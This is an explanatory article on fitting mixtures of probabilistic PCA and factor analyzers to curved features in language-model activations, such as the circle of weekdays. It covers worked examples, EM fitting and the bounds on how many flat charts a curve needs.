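# Mixtures of local linear models for curved features in neural networks

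## Curved features and the idea of covering them with flat pieces

Mixtures of local linear models describe a curved shape by covering it with many small flat pieces. Each piece has a centre and a few axes, and a rule determines which piece applies where. Statisticians developed the basic versions in the 1990s. Interpretability researchers, who try to find out what the numbers inside a neural network represent, now fit these mixtures to language models because some of the things a language model represents lie along curves and surfaces.

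### Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation at that layer. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a mid-sized open-weight model, the list has 3,584 numbers. We can treat these numbers as the coordinates of a point in a 3,584-dimensional space and then ask geometric questions, such as whether a group of activations falls on a line or a curve.

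A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in its activations, such as being in Arabic or mentioning the Eiffel Tower. In the simplest account, each feature has its own direction, and an activation is the sum of the directions of the features present. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) describes this account, called the linear representation hypothesis. Under it, activations can represent far more features than they have dimensions. Only a few features are present in any one input, and a space with thousands of dimensions has a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions, so the features interfere very little.

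A sparse autoencoder (SAE) turns the hypothesis into a procedure. It learns a long list of directions, the rows of a matrix D, and rebuilds each activation x as a weighted sum of a few of them. The weights form a code z, with one number for each direction and nearly all of the numbers at zero. In the notation of Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, training minimises

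$$\|x - zD\|^2 + \lambda R(z), \qquad z = \mathrm{ReLU}(xW).$$

The left-hand term is the error of the rebuilt activation. R(z) penalizes codes that use many directions, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. W is the matrix that produces the code, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A latent is one entry of the code together with its direction. Researchers label a latent by looking at the texts on which its entry is large.

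This works well for properties that are either present or absent. Temperature is harder because it takes a range of values. In *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, an explainer from the interpretability company Goodfire, one latent is labeled "Cold weather and its effects" and another responds to extreme heat. The two fire at opposite ends of one continuous curve.

### The circle of weekdays

The standard example of a curved feature is the day of the week. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) took SAEs for two open language models, GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, and grouped latents with similar directions. They rebuilt activations from one group at a time. In one group, the seven days lay in a ring in calendar order, with Sunday next to Monday. Another group held a ring of months, and in GPT-2 a third held the years of the twentieth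 century.

A ring in a plot could still be two simpler features plotted together, so Engels and colleagues defined when a feature is reducible. Latitude and longitude reduce to two parts that vary more or less independently, and breeds of dog reduce to alternatives that never occur together. They ranked 1,000 groups in GPT-2 by how hard they were to split in either way, and the groups for days, months and years came 9th, 28th and 15th. They found few other interpretable shapes and could not tell whether such features are rare or their method misses them.

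Seven points in a ring do not show that the feature is a continuous curve. To test whether activations can also lie between the points for the days, the same group gave Mistral phrases such as "very late on Monday". The activations moved from Monday's point towards Tuesday's, and those for "very early" phrases moved the other way.

Calling the weekday feature a circle is a simplification. Its strength also varies, which makes the full shape closer to a cone, and Modell and colleagues show that the ring moves up and down in a third dimension that a flat plot hides. They also found that the years from 1900 to 1999 follow a bending line in GPT-2, in almost perfect calendar order (a rank correlation of 0.97 or higher), and that the names of colours form a loop in the order of the colour wheel in a text-embedding model from OpenAI. Bhalla and colleagues found curves for ages and temperatures in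 Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. Most papers call these shapes feature manifolds or concept manifolds, after the mathematical term for a space that looks flat at close range. Bhalla and colleagues concede that the term is partly aspirational, since nobody has shown that real activations meet the strict definition.

### Intrinsic dimension and span dimension

If we treat the weekday feature as an ideal circle of radius r, every point on it has the form (r cos θ, r sin θ). The angle θ alone determines where a point lies, so the circle's intrinsic dimension is one. The smallest flat space that contains the circle is a plane, so the circle's span dimension is two.

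The plane contains the circle, but it also contains points that don't represent any day. These include the centre, which is the average of all seven days, and everything outside the circle. They also include the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday, which is in a region where the model never puts a weekday. A single direction in the plane doesn't put the days in order either. For example, Tuesday and Thursday have the same coordinate along the axis from the centre to Wednesday. Knowing the plane is enough to locate the feature, but identifying the day also requires the angle around the circle.

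Bhalla and colleagues express this division by writing a point on a curved feature as γ(θ)V + b, where V and b fix the flat subspace and γ gives the shape that the feature traces inside it. A small group of latents can supply V but does not by itself supply γ.

A one-dimensional feature can curve through many more dimensions than the two a circle needs. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic, predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The model has to track the number of characters since the last line break. This count is a single number, but the average activations for counts from 1 to 150 trace a twisting curve that needs six dimensions to capture 95% of its variance. A linear regression on the activations still predicts the count with an R² of 0.985, so a successful linear readout is weak evidence that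 the feature itself is straight.

Modell and colleagues offer a reason for the extra bending. Much of what one layer passes to the next goes through linear maps, which can only form weighted sums of the curve's coordinates. If later layers use the square or cube of a quantity as well as the quantity itself, the curve has to bend through more dimensions to provide them.

### Whether networks compute with their curves

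A curve in the activations could be a by-product of the training data that no later layer uses. GPT-2's activations contain a circle of weekdays, but the model correctly answers only 8 of 49 questions of the type "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answers 31 correctly. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, Engels and colleagues moved the activation of the day's token to another day's place on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) found that moving an activation along the weekday curve in Llama-3.1-8B shifts the answer smoothly through the neighbouring days, while moving it along a straight line makes the answer jump.

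*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B adds months and weekdays by ordinary addition rather than by rotating around a circle. Asked for the month six months after August, the model computes 6 + 8 = 14, then converts 14 to February. Copying the relevant part of the activation from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February" about as often as it gets such questions right unaided. The sum forms at layer 18 on the last token of the prompt, but a probe can't reliably detect the circle of months or weekdays on that token until layers 22 to 25.

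These findings are compatible. The swaps by Engels and colleagues act on the token that names the day, before the addition, and Wurgaft and colleagues worked by default at layer 28, after it. On that reading the circle holds the day in the question and later the day in the answer, and the arithmetic in between happens elsewhere. It does not happen on straight lines, though. Feucht and colleagues find the sum on circles of its own, with periods of 2, 5 and 10. (The models are not all the same, so the fit is plausible and no more than that.)

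The line-breaking task gives better evidence that a model computes with the curve itself. According to Gurnee and colleagues, attention heads, the parts of the network that carry information between tokens, rotate the curve for the current character count against a similar curve for the line width, so that the two align near the end of the line. Swapping the count within the six-dimensional subspace was enough to change where the model broke the line. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) gives less clear evidence on the same task. Removing an idealized helix of character counts had little effect within the usual range of line widths and raised the error as lines grew wider. But that helix fits the unmodified model's activations poorly over the full range of counts (R² of 0.18), so the weak effect may reflect this poor fit more than the role of the actual curve.

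Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) present evidence on the other side in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*. They asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the larger of two numbers, which it always gets right for two-digit numbers. At layer 13, the activations for the first number lie on a visible curve. They wanted to know whether the comparison depends on the curve or on something simpler within it.

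To find out, they used distributed alignment search to look for a single direction that controls the answer. The method adjusts a direction until swapping the activation's component along it has the predicted effect on the output. They fitted the direction on 128 examples and tested it on 400 others. In one test, the model reads 99 and 61 in one run and 12 and 61 in another. The experimenters replace the component along the direction in the second run with the one from the first, and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. If the direction carries the size that the model compares, the model should now treat the first number as larger and answer "12", because it still copies the digits of 12. The model gave the predicted answer in 94% of cases.

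Hindupur and colleagues then followed the number through the network. An attention head in layer 14 copies the first number's size to the second number's token. It writes this size along a direction almost perpendicular to the one that holds the second number's size. The two sizes together define a point in a plane, and a straight line in that plane separates the pairs in which the first number is larger from the rest. Neurons in layer 14 compare the numbers within limited ranges, and neurons in layer 15 combine these local comparisons into a single result. Freezing twelve such neurons removed much of the effect of a swap in the plane.

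Swapping the whole activation at the first number's token, including everything else stored there, produced the predicted answer in only 7% of cases. The direction found by an optimiser did much better, which raises the suspicion that it changes the answer through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge this risk in the method, and their main response is the evidence from the attention head and the neurons. They also claim only that the direction is sufficient to change the answer, so the model might still be able to work without it.

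The curve for numbers bends, but it runs from small to large, and one direction can still put its points in order. No direction can do this for a circle, so Hindupur and colleagues limit their claim to concepts that fit on a number line without repeating. This straight-line shortcut is not available for weekdays, which repeat. But the work on Llama shows that a model may do its calculations on a different shape, so a good description of a curve does not by itself explain how the network uses it.

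### Charts and atlases

The span of a curve does not describe the curve, so we need another way to describe it. Geographers have a similar problem with the globe. A single flat map cannot show the whole globe without cuts or distortion, but a flat street map of one city is usable because the ground hardly curves over a few kilometres. An atlas collects many such maps, each usable for its own region. Neighbouring maps overlap, so some towns appear on both.

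In mathematics, a chart gives flat coordinates to one patch of a curved space, an atlas is a set of charts that covers the whole space, and a transition map converts coordinates in one chart into coordinates in an overlapping one. In work on activations, a chart is only approximate. It is a straight or flat piece that lies close to the data, and it consists of a centre c, a few axes through the centre, and the region in which it applies. If the axes are the columns of a matrix A, the chart approximates a nearby activation as c + At, where t holds the local coordinates. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) models the activations of language models as a collection of such pieces.

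On the weekday circle, one chart might be centred at Wednesday, with a single axis along the tangent, running from Tuesday's side to Thursday's. Tuesday then has a negative coordinate, Wednesday zero and Thursday a positive one, so the coordinate puts neighbouring days in order. One coordinate is enough because the circle's intrinsic dimension is one. The axis is straight, so it gets further from the circle as it extends away from Wednesday, and by Friday another chart is needed.

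A list of the charts' seven centres and seven axes does not show that Wednesday's chart adjoins Thursday's, or that all seven belong to one feature. SAEs already have this problem, because different latents often cover different stretches of the same curve, a pattern that papers call tiling. If charts do the same, an interpreter still has to work out which pieces belong together, with patches in place of directions.

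An activation near the boundary between two charts, such as between Wednesday and Thursday, may fit both about equally well, but the approximation does not require their coordinates to agree. One chart's axis may point forwards through the week while its neighbour's points backwards. Moving an activation along the curve from Monday to Friday means crossing several of these boundaries.

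## How mixtures of principal component and factor analyzers work

Principal component analysis (PCA) fits a single flat piece to a set of points. Local PCA extended this to many pieces. Later probabilistic mixtures modeled each piece as a distribution, which provides a rule for deciding which piece applies to a given activation.

### One flat piece

Take N activations x₁, …, x_N, each a list of d numbers. PCA computes their mean μ and their covariance matrix

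$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} (x_n-\mu)(x_n-\mu)^\top ,$$

whose entry in row i and column j measures how far coordinates i and j vary together. It then finds the eigenvectors of S. These are perpendicular directions u for which Su = λu, and the number λ is the variance of the data along u. PCA keeps the q directions with the largest variances as the columns of a matrix U. It describes each activation by q coordinates, t = Uᵀ(x − μ), and rebuilds it as μ + Ut. No other flat piece with q dimensions gives a smaller total squared error.

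PCA describes the weekday circle poorly. Seven evenly spaced points on a circle of radius r have the same variance, r²/2, along every direction in the plane. With one axis, PCA therefore loses half the variance, and the choice of axis is arbitrary. With two axes, it recovers the plane but doesn't capture the fact that the points lie on a circle.

### Local PCA

In *Fast Non-Linear Dimension Reduction*, Kambhatla and Leen first cluster the data, assigning each point to the nearest of several centres, and then run PCA separately inside each cluster. The clusters and their axes form a set of charts, and an encoded point consists of its cluster's number and a few coordinates along that cluster's axes.

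The clustering in this version takes no account of the axes. A point can be close to one centre and still lie far from the flat piece through it, while a piece with a more distant centre passes right through the point. Kambhatla and Leen therefore tried a second rule, which assigns x to the cluster k with the smallest squared distance to the flat piece itself:

$$e_k^2 = \|(I - U_kU_k^\top)(x-\mu_k)\|^2 .$$

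Here μ_k is the centre of cluster k, the columns of U_k are its axes, and I is the identity matrix. Multiplying by I − U_kU_kᵀ removes the part of x − μ_k that the axes can reproduce, so e_k² is the reconstruction error. The algorithm alternates between assigning points to clusters and refitting each cluster's centre and axes.

They tested both rules on recordings of vowels, which they reduced from 32 numbers to two. Ordinary PCA had an error of 0.0060 (as a fraction of the data's mean squared length). Local PCA had an error of 0.0037 when clustering by distance to the centre and 0.0031 when clustering by reconstruction error. The best of their neural networks with a two-unit bottleneck had an error of 0.0055 and took about a hundred times as long to train. On images of faces, with only 120 training examples, a network had a lower error than the better version of local PCA (0.052 against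 0.099).

Assigning points by reconstruction error can give a flat piece several separate patches of the surface instead of one neighbourhood, which is a drawback for anyone who wants charts. A flat piece extends forever, so it can pass close to points far from its centre and reconstruct them well. Tipping and Bishop (1999), in *Mixtures of Probabilistic Principal Component Analysers*, used this rule to fit twelve planes to points on a hemisphere and kept the best of 100 runs. Some planes ended up with several separate patches because the planes cut through one another beneath the surface.

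### Giving each piece a probability distribution

Tipping and Bishop's remedy was to rewrite PCA as a recipe for generating data. For one piece, the recipe is

$$x = \mu + Wz + \varepsilon, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

We draw q local coordinates z independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance one. The d × q matrix W turns these coordinates into a displacement from the centre μ. Its columns are called the loadings, and their number, q, is the rank of the piece. The last term, ε, adds independent noise with the same variance σ² to every coordinate of x. μ and the loadings correspond to the centre and axes of the charts in the previous section, but the length of a loading now matters too, because it sets how far the data usually spread in that direction.

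Points generated in this way form a Gaussian cloud with covariance

$$C = WW^\top + \sigma^2 I .$$

The cloud is wide along the loadings and thin in all other directions, and it fades with distance from μ, so the flat piece has a soft edge. Tipping and Bishop fit W and σ² by maximizing the likelihood, which is the probability density of the observed data treated as a function of the model's parameters. They proved that, for a single piece, the best loadings span the same subspace as the first q axes of PCA, and the best noise variance σ² is the average variance along the directions PCA discards.

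The benefit comes with several pieces. A mixture of K components has the density

$$p(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\,\mathcal{N}(x;\mu_k,C_k),$$

$$\mathcal{N}(x;\mu_k,C_k) = (2\pi)^{-d/2}\,|C_k|^{-1/2}\exp\!\left(-\tfrac12 (x-\mu_k)^\top C_k^{-1}(x-\mu_k)\right).$$

The weight π_k is the share of the data that comes from component k, so the weights are positive and add up to one. The determinant |C_k| measures how much space the component's cloud fills, and a larger cloud has a lower peak density. To generate a point, we pick a component at random according to the weights and then sample the point from that component.

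Given a point, Bayes' rule runs this backwards. The probability that component k produced x is its responsibility,

$$r_k(x) = \frac{\pi_k\,\mathcal{N}(x;\mu_k,C_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\pi_j\,\mathcal{N}(x;\mu_j,C_j)} .$$

The responsibilities for a point add up to one. For most points, one component has nearly all the responsibility, but two components can share it if the point lies between them.

We can see how this differs from local PCA by splitting the exponent. Let t_j be the point's coordinate along the j-th principal axis of component k, and λ_j the component's variance along that axis. Then

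$$(x-\mu_k)^\top C_k^{-1}(x-\mu_k) = \sum_{j=1}^{q}\frac{t_j^2}{\lambda_j} + \frac{e_k^2}{\sigma_k^2} .$$

Local PCA with the reconstruction rule assigns points using only e_k². The mixture also penalizes distance from a component's center along its axes, which keeps the component from being assigned points on the other side of the hemisphere.

This tends to increase reconstruction error. When Tipping and Bishop compared the mixture with local PCA on six data sets, local PCA usually had the lower error, as expected, because it minimises that error directly. The mixture did better on measurements from an oil pipeline, where the data fall into separate clusters and local PCA often stretched one piece across two of them. It also did better on image compression, when they trained on the left half of a photograph and tested on the right half. Tipping and Bishop suggest that soft assignment helps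 here because points in neighbouring regions partly influence each component's axes, which makes the axes less dependent on a few examples.

Their example most like a curved feature was a set of 500 noisy points along a spiral in three dimensions. Eight components with one loading each followed the spiral, with their long axes along the curve. Eight Gaussians that could stretch only along the coordinate axes fitted much worse, with an average log-likelihood per point of −2.72, against −1.43 for the components with loadings.

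### Separate noise for each coordinate

Ghahramani and Hinton (1996), in *The EM Algorithm for Mixtures of Factor Analyzers*, had already built a similar mixture from factor analysis, an older statistical method. The recipe for component k is

$$x = \mu_k + W_k z + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\Psi), \qquad C_k = W_kW_k^\top + \Psi .$$

Factor analysis differs from probabilistic PCA only in its noise covariance Ψ (psi), a diagonal matrix with one variance for each of the d coordinates. If all of these variances equal σ², the model is probabilistic PCA. In Ghahramani and Hinton's mixture, all components share one Ψ, as though the noise came from the measuring instrument, whereas each of Tipping and Bishop's components has its own σ_k².

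The change matters when one coordinate varies a lot on its own. Suppose the first two of three coordinates each have variance 1.1 and their covariance is 1, while the third is independent of both and has variance 5. The first PCA axis points along the third coordinate, the direction of largest variance. Factor analysis with one loading can treat the third coordinate as noise and use the loading (1, 1, 0) for the variation that the first two share.

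The better choice depends on the data. Tipping and Bishop show that if we rotate the data space, the PCA solution rotates with it. Factor analysis lacks this property, but if we rescale a single coordinate, for example from metres to centimetres, its solution rescales to match. A separate noise variance for each coordinate therefore makes most sense when the individual coordinates are meaningful. *From Directions to Regions*, which brought these mixtures to language models, uses factor analyzers with a shared Ψ.

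We also need a component's local coordinates for a given activation. The noise prevents us from recovering z exactly, but its average value given x, called the posterior mean, has a simple formula:

$$\hat z_k = (I + W_k^\top\Psi^{-1}W_k)^{-1}\,W_k^\top\Psi^{-1}(x-\mu_k).$$

Multiplying by Ψ⁻¹ gives noisy coordinates less influence. The component then rebuilds the activation as μ_k + W_kẑ_k. Computing ẑ_k requires inverting only a q × q matrix, and a standard identity reduces the inversion of C_k to the same small problem, so the method remains practical when activations have thousands of dimensions.

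### A worked example with two components

Put component A's centre at (0, 0) with the single loading (1, 0), so that its axis is horizontal. Component B has its centre at (1, 2) and the loading (0, 1), so its axis is vertical. The noise variance is 0.01 in both coordinates and the two weights are equal. The covariances are

$$C_A = \begin{pmatrix}1.01 & 0\\ 0 & 0.01\end{pmatrix}, \qquad C_B = \begin{pmatrix}0.01 & 0\\ 0 & 1.01\end{pmatrix}.$$

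The point x = (1, 0.4) is √(1² + 0.4²) ≈ 1.08 from A's centre and 1.60 from B's, so a rule based on the nearest centre would assign it to A.

The mixture divides each squared displacement by the variance in that direction. For A this gives 1/1.01 + 0.16/0.01 ≈ 16.99, nearly all of it from the vertical displacement of 0.4, which is four standard deviations of noise. For B, the horizontal displacement is zero, and the vertical one gives 2.56/1.01 ≈ 2.53. The two determinants are equal, so the ratio of the densities is

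$$\frac{\mathcal{N}(x;\mu_B,C_B)}{\mathcal{N}(x;\mu_A,C_A)} = \exp\!\left(\frac{16.99-2.53}{2}\right) \approx 1{,}380 .$$

B's responsibility is therefore about 1,380/1,381, or 0.999, although A's centre is closer.

B's local coordinate for the point is

$$\hat z_B = \frac{0.4 - 2}{1 + 0.01} \approx -1.58 ,$$

which places it about 1.6 units below B's centre. The reconstruction is (1, 2) − 1.58 × (0, 1) ≈ (1, 0.42). A, by comparison, would rebuild the point as (0.99, 0) and lose its height.

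B misses the point by 0.016, even though the point lies exactly on B's axis, because the posterior mean shrinks towards the centre. It shrinks because the recipe makes small values of z more likely than large ones. Tipping and Bishop give a correction for probabilistic PCA that restores the ordinary projection, which here means multiplying the coordinate by 1.01. The shrinkage hardly matters with so little noise, but it grows when the noise variance is large compared with the variance along a loading.

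A second point, (1, −0.1), shows the penalty for distance along an axis. It also lies exactly on B's axis, so B could reconstruct it without error by projection, while it is 0.1 away from A's axis. Local PCA with the reconstruction rule would assign it to B. The mixture instead gives A a responsibility of 0.77, because the point is 2.1 units from B's centre along the axis and the exponents are 4.37 for B and 1.99 for A.

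### Why single loadings have no fixed meaning

It is tempting to read each loading as one way in which activations vary within a region. The model does not justify this when a component has more than one loading. Let Q be any rotation of the local coordinates, so that QQᵀ = I, and replace W_k by W_kQ. Then

$$(W_kQ)(W_kQ)^\top = W_kQQ^\top W_k^\top = W_kW_k^\top .$$

The covariance stays the same, so each activation's density and responsibilities do too. The local coordinates change from ẑ_k to Qᵀẑ_k, but the reconstruction does not change, since W_kQQᵀẑ_k = W_kẑ_k.

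For instance, a component in three dimensions might have the loadings (2, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). A rotation by 45 degrees turns them into roughly (1.41, 0.71, 0) and (−1.41, 0.71, 0). Both pairs give the same Gaussian cloud, so two training runs could end with different pairs. A label such as "verb tense" given to the first loading in one run would then not carry over to the other. Both pairs span the same plane, which the data can identify. With a single loading, as in the example of A and B, only the sign is undetermined.

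We can choose particular axes by convention. For probabilistic PCA, Tipping and Bishop show that the eigenvectors of WᵀW give the rotation, and that undoing it recovers the principal axes in order of variance, provided no two variances are equal. This makes the axes repeatable but not meaningful, because a property of interest need not lie along the direction of greatest variance. For this reason, *From Directions to Regions* treats the local subspace as the unit to interpret.

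Factor analysis also has an ambiguity between loadings and noise. If component A had its own diagonal noise matrix, it would not need a loading, because noise variances of 1.01 and 0.01 would produce the same covariance. Sharing Ψ with B rules this out, because B's variance in the horizontal direction is only 0.01.

In *Learning Mixtures of Nonparametric and Convolutional Measures on Effectively Low-dimensional Affine Spaces*, Chakraborty and Nguyen (2026) prove that, under general conditions, the simplest representation of a mixture of flat pieces with noise is unique. Their result covers a broad family of such mixtures, including both models described here. This is reassuring when the data really come from a few flat pieces, but data on a curve do not. If activations were spread evenly around a perfect circle, with equal noise in all directions, we could rotate the entire set of charts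 around the circle by any angle and fit the data just as well. The positions of the centres would then result from the fit and would not mark special points on the circle.

### One round of expectation-maximization

If we knew which component produced each point, we could fit the mixture easily by running PCA on each group. We could also compute the responsibilities if we knew the components. Since we know neither, expectation-maximization (EM) starts from a guess and alternates between computing the responsibilities and refitting the components.

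In the expectation step, we hold the components fixed and compute r_nk, the responsibility of each component k for each point n. In the example, the point (1, −0.1) would count as 0.77 of a point for A and 0.23 of a point for B.

In the maximization step, we hold these numbers fixed and update the components. For a mixture of probabilistic PCA, the new weight, centre and local covariance are

$$\pi_k = \frac1N\sum_n r_{nk}, \qquad \mu_k = \frac{\sum_n r_{nk}x_n}{\sum_n r_{nk}}, \qquad S_k = \frac{\sum_n r_{nk}(x_n-\mu_k)(x_n-\mu_k)^\top}{\sum_n r_{nk}} .$$

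The component's weight is its average responsibility, and its centre is the mean of the data weighted by responsibility. The loadings are the first q eigenvectors of S_k, as in ordinary PCA, each scaled by √(λ_j − σ_k²), and σ_k² is the average of the remaining eigenvalues. Fitting a component therefore amounts to running PCA on the whole data set with most points weighted close to zero.

Fitting factor analyzers takes more computation, because PCA does not give the best W and Ψ when the noise differs between coordinates. Ghahramani and Hinton's expectation step also computes the posterior mean and covariance of z for each point and component. The maximization step is then a weighted linear regression that predicts x from z. The slopes are the new loadings, the intercept is the new centre, and the leftover variance in each coordinate goes into Ψ.

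A round of EM can never lower the likelihood. We repeat until it stops rising noticeably.

### Gradient descent on the same likelihood

One can also fit the mixture the way people train neural networks. *From Directions to Regions* computes the average −log p(x) over a batch of activations and reduces it by adjusting the centres, loadings, noise and weights together in small steps.

The responsibilities appear here as well, though nobody has to compute them as a separate stage. The derivative of log p(x) with respect to a centre is

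$$\frac{\partial \log p(x)}{\partial \mu_k} = r_k(x)\,C_k^{-1}(x-\mu_k),$$

so each activation pulls on a centre in proportion to that component's responsibility for it. If we sum these pulls over the data set and multiply the total by C_k/Σ_n r_nk, we get exactly the move that EM makes. Xu and Jordan (1994) derived this kind of relation for Gaussian mixtures in general: an EM step is the gradient multiplied by a particular matrix. The two methods climb the same surface with steps of different length and direction.

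EM needs no step size, which Ghahramani and Hinton counted as an advantage over an earlier method that ran gradient descent inside each round. Plain gradient descent can overshoot and lower the likelihood. But it is attractive for very large data sets because it updates the model after every batch, while standard EM goes through all the data before each update. Kruse, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Simplifying Flow Matching Transformations with Low-Rank Mixture Models* that EM can save memory by adding up the sums for the maximization step batch by batch.

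### Starting points and failed components

Both methods improve an initial guess and can end at a local optimum, where no small change helps but a different arrangement would fit better. For example, two components may share one cluster while a third covers two clusters. If two components start identical, they receive identical responsibilities and updates, so EM never separates them.

Training commonly starts from K-means, a simpler clustering algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of K centres, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats. *From Directions to Regions* ran it on a sample of four million activations to place the centres, and began with equal weights and random loadings. This spreads the components over the data, but K-means uses only the distance to each centre, so it would put the point (1, 0.4) with A. Training then has to correct such assignments,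 and may miss some. The result of K-means also depends on its initial centres. With small data sets one can try many random starts and keep the best result, as Tipping and Bishop did with their 100 runs, but this takes a lot of compute for large models.

An individual component can also fail if its centre starts far from all the data, because its responsibilities are then close to zero at every data point. EM gives such a component almost no weight. In gradient descent, the factor r_k(x) makes the gradient that could move the centre towards the data very small, so the component stays in the model without describing any of the data.

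The opposite failure, collapse, can happen when a component with its own noise level is responsible for no more than q + 1 points. A flat piece of q dimensions can pass through all of these exactly, so the leftover variance is zero and σ_k² shrinks towards zero. The density at those points and the likelihood then grow without limit, although the component has only memorised a few examples. A shared Ψ makes collapse harder, because shrinking the noise for one component shrinks it for all the others, whose points then fit worse. A minimum value for the noise variances is a more direct safeguard.

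### Choosing the number of components and their rank

The likelihood on the training data can't determine how many components to use or how many loadings each should have, because adding either lets the model fit the same points more closely. In an extreme case, Kambhatla and Leen fitted local PCA to all 160 images in their face experiments, with 50 clusters and five axes per cluster, and got an error of 0.0009, against 0.41 for ordinary PCA. But each cluster had only about three images on average, and five axes can reproduce up to six points exactly. Because no images were held back, the small error is poor evidence that the method found the shape of the data.

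A low rank limits overfitting by reducing the number of parameters. A full covariance matrix for activations with 3,584 dimensions has about 6.4 million free parameters, while a probabilistic PCA component of rank 10 needs about 36,000. Tipping and Bishop tested the effect on a spiral with 100 training points. Eight Gaussians with full covariances had the best average log-likelihood on the training points (−1.47, against −1.65 for components of rank one). On 1,000 new points, the rank-one components did better than the full covariances (−2.37 against −3.09).

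Ghahramani and Hinton recommend choosing K and q by fitting models with several values of each and keeping the pair with the highest likelihood on held-out data. This search takes a lot of computation, so they also mention growing or pruning a single mixture. In *Variational Inference for Bayesian Mixtures of Factor Analysers*, Ghahramani and Beal present a Bayesian method that infers the number of components and gives each its own rank.

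In practice, people often fix the number of components and their ranks in advance. Kruse and colleagues used between 10 and 64 components with ranks from 4 to 16 on tabular data and images. *From Directions to Regions* varied the number of components from 1,000 to 32,000 and gave them all rank 10 to balance detail against training compute. A rank chosen in advance does not measure a feature's intrinsic dimension.

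The best number of components does not measure the number of features either. Held-out likelihood improves when the mixture describes more closely where the data lie, so with enough data the best fit to a single smooth curve may need dozens of components. Tipping and Bishop's work on handwritten digits shows this on a small scale. They used ten components of rank 10 for each digit, and different components captured different styles of writing it. They knew which ten components belonged to the digit 2 because they had fitted a separate mixture to the labelled images of each digit, but a mixture trained on unlabelled activations does not provide that grouping.

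## How many flat pieces a curved feature needs

A flat chart gets farther from a curved feature as it extends, so a more accurate description needs more charts. For a circle, we can calculate the error for any number of charts. We can use the same reasoning to find how fast the number of charts has to grow on surfaces with more dimensions.

### Covering a circle with straight lines

We can cut a circle of radius r into K equal arcs and fit the best straight line to each. Each arc extends an angle a = π/K on either side of its midpoint. If we turn the circle so that one midpoint lies on the horizontal axis, the points of that arc are (r cos θ, r sin θ), with θ spread evenly from −a to a.

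With two or more arcs, the points vary most in the vertical direction. The best line is therefore vertical and passes through their mean horizontal position, r sin(a)/a. The mean squared error e² is the variance of the horizontal positions:

$$e^2 = r^2\left[\frac12 + \frac{\sin 2a}{4a} - \left(\frac{\sin a}{a}\right)^2\right].$$

When a is small, cos θ is close to 1 − θ²/2. The variance of θ²/2 over the arc is a⁴/45, so

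$$e \approx \frac{r\,a^2}{3\sqrt5}.$$

The exact formula gives a root-mean-square error of 0.088r for four charts, 0.023r for eight and 0.006r for sixteen. Doubling the number of charts K halves a and cuts the error about fourfold. The error is largest at the ends of each arc, where it reaches about ra²/3, more than twice the root-mean-square value.

Neighbouring weekdays on the circle are 0.87r apart. Even with four charts, the largest error is 0.19r, so a rebuilt point stays closest to its own day. Placing "very late on Monday" correctly between Monday and Tuesday takes more precision.

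Most of this accuracy comes from the axes. If we kept only the eight centres and reconstructed each point as its nearest centre, the error would be 0.22r. Matching the accuracy of eight charts would take about 80 centres.

### More dimensions

On any smooth curve or surface, the gap between the surface and a tangent piece grows with the square of the distance h from the point where they touch. The gap is roughly κh²/2, where κ is the curvature (1/r for a circle). A chart with error e can therefore extend to a distance proportional to √(e/κ). If the feature has intrinsic dimension m, one chart covers a region whose size is proportional to the m-th power of that distance. For a feature of total size V (a length when m is one, an area when m is two), the number of charts grows roughly as

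$$K \propto V\left(\frac{\kappa}{e}\right)^{m/2}.$$

Cutting the error to a hundredth of its value takes 10 times as many charts on a curve, 100 times as many on a surface, and 100,000 times as many when m is five. Small charts are therefore practical for weekdays, years and colours, but they quickly become impractical as the number of intrinsic dimensions grows.

Canas, Poggio and Rosasco (2012), in *Learning Manifolds with K-Means and K-Flats*, prove a version of this rule. For large K, the mean squared error of the best K flat pieces falls at least as fast as K to the power −4/m. For a surface with one dimension fewer than the space around it, the constant depends on the square root of the curvature at each point, added up over the whole surface, so one small, sharply bent region hardly changes it. The circle fits this pattern, with a mean squared error close to π⁴r²/(45K⁴).

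Some surfaces need fewer charts than m suggests. A cone bends around its axis but is straight along its sides, so long, narrow charts can run from the tip to the rim. The number of charts therefore grows only as fast as it would for a curve. This is relevant to weekdays, whose full shape is closer to a cone than a circle.

### Reach and an exact covering bound

Other bounds hold at a stated scale, not only for large K. They use the reach of a surface, which Herbert Federer introduced in 1959. The reach is the largest distance τ such that every point closer than τ to the surface has exactly one nearest point on it. A circle of radius r has reach r, because its centre is equally close to every point on the circle. A plane has infinite reach (Liu, Havrilla and colleagues, 2023, *Deep Nonparametric Estimation of Intrinsic Data Structures by Chart Autoencoders*).

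*Estimating the Reach of a Manifold* (2017) shows that a surface can have a small reach either because it bends sharply somewhere or because two distant parts of it come close together at a bottleneck. *The bottleneck degree of algebraic varieties* (2019) gives the reach as the smaller of the minimum radius of curvature and half the width of the narrowest bottleneck. A horseshoe of radius 1 whose tips are 0.2 apart has a reach of only 0.1, because the point halfway between the tips is 0.1 from both.

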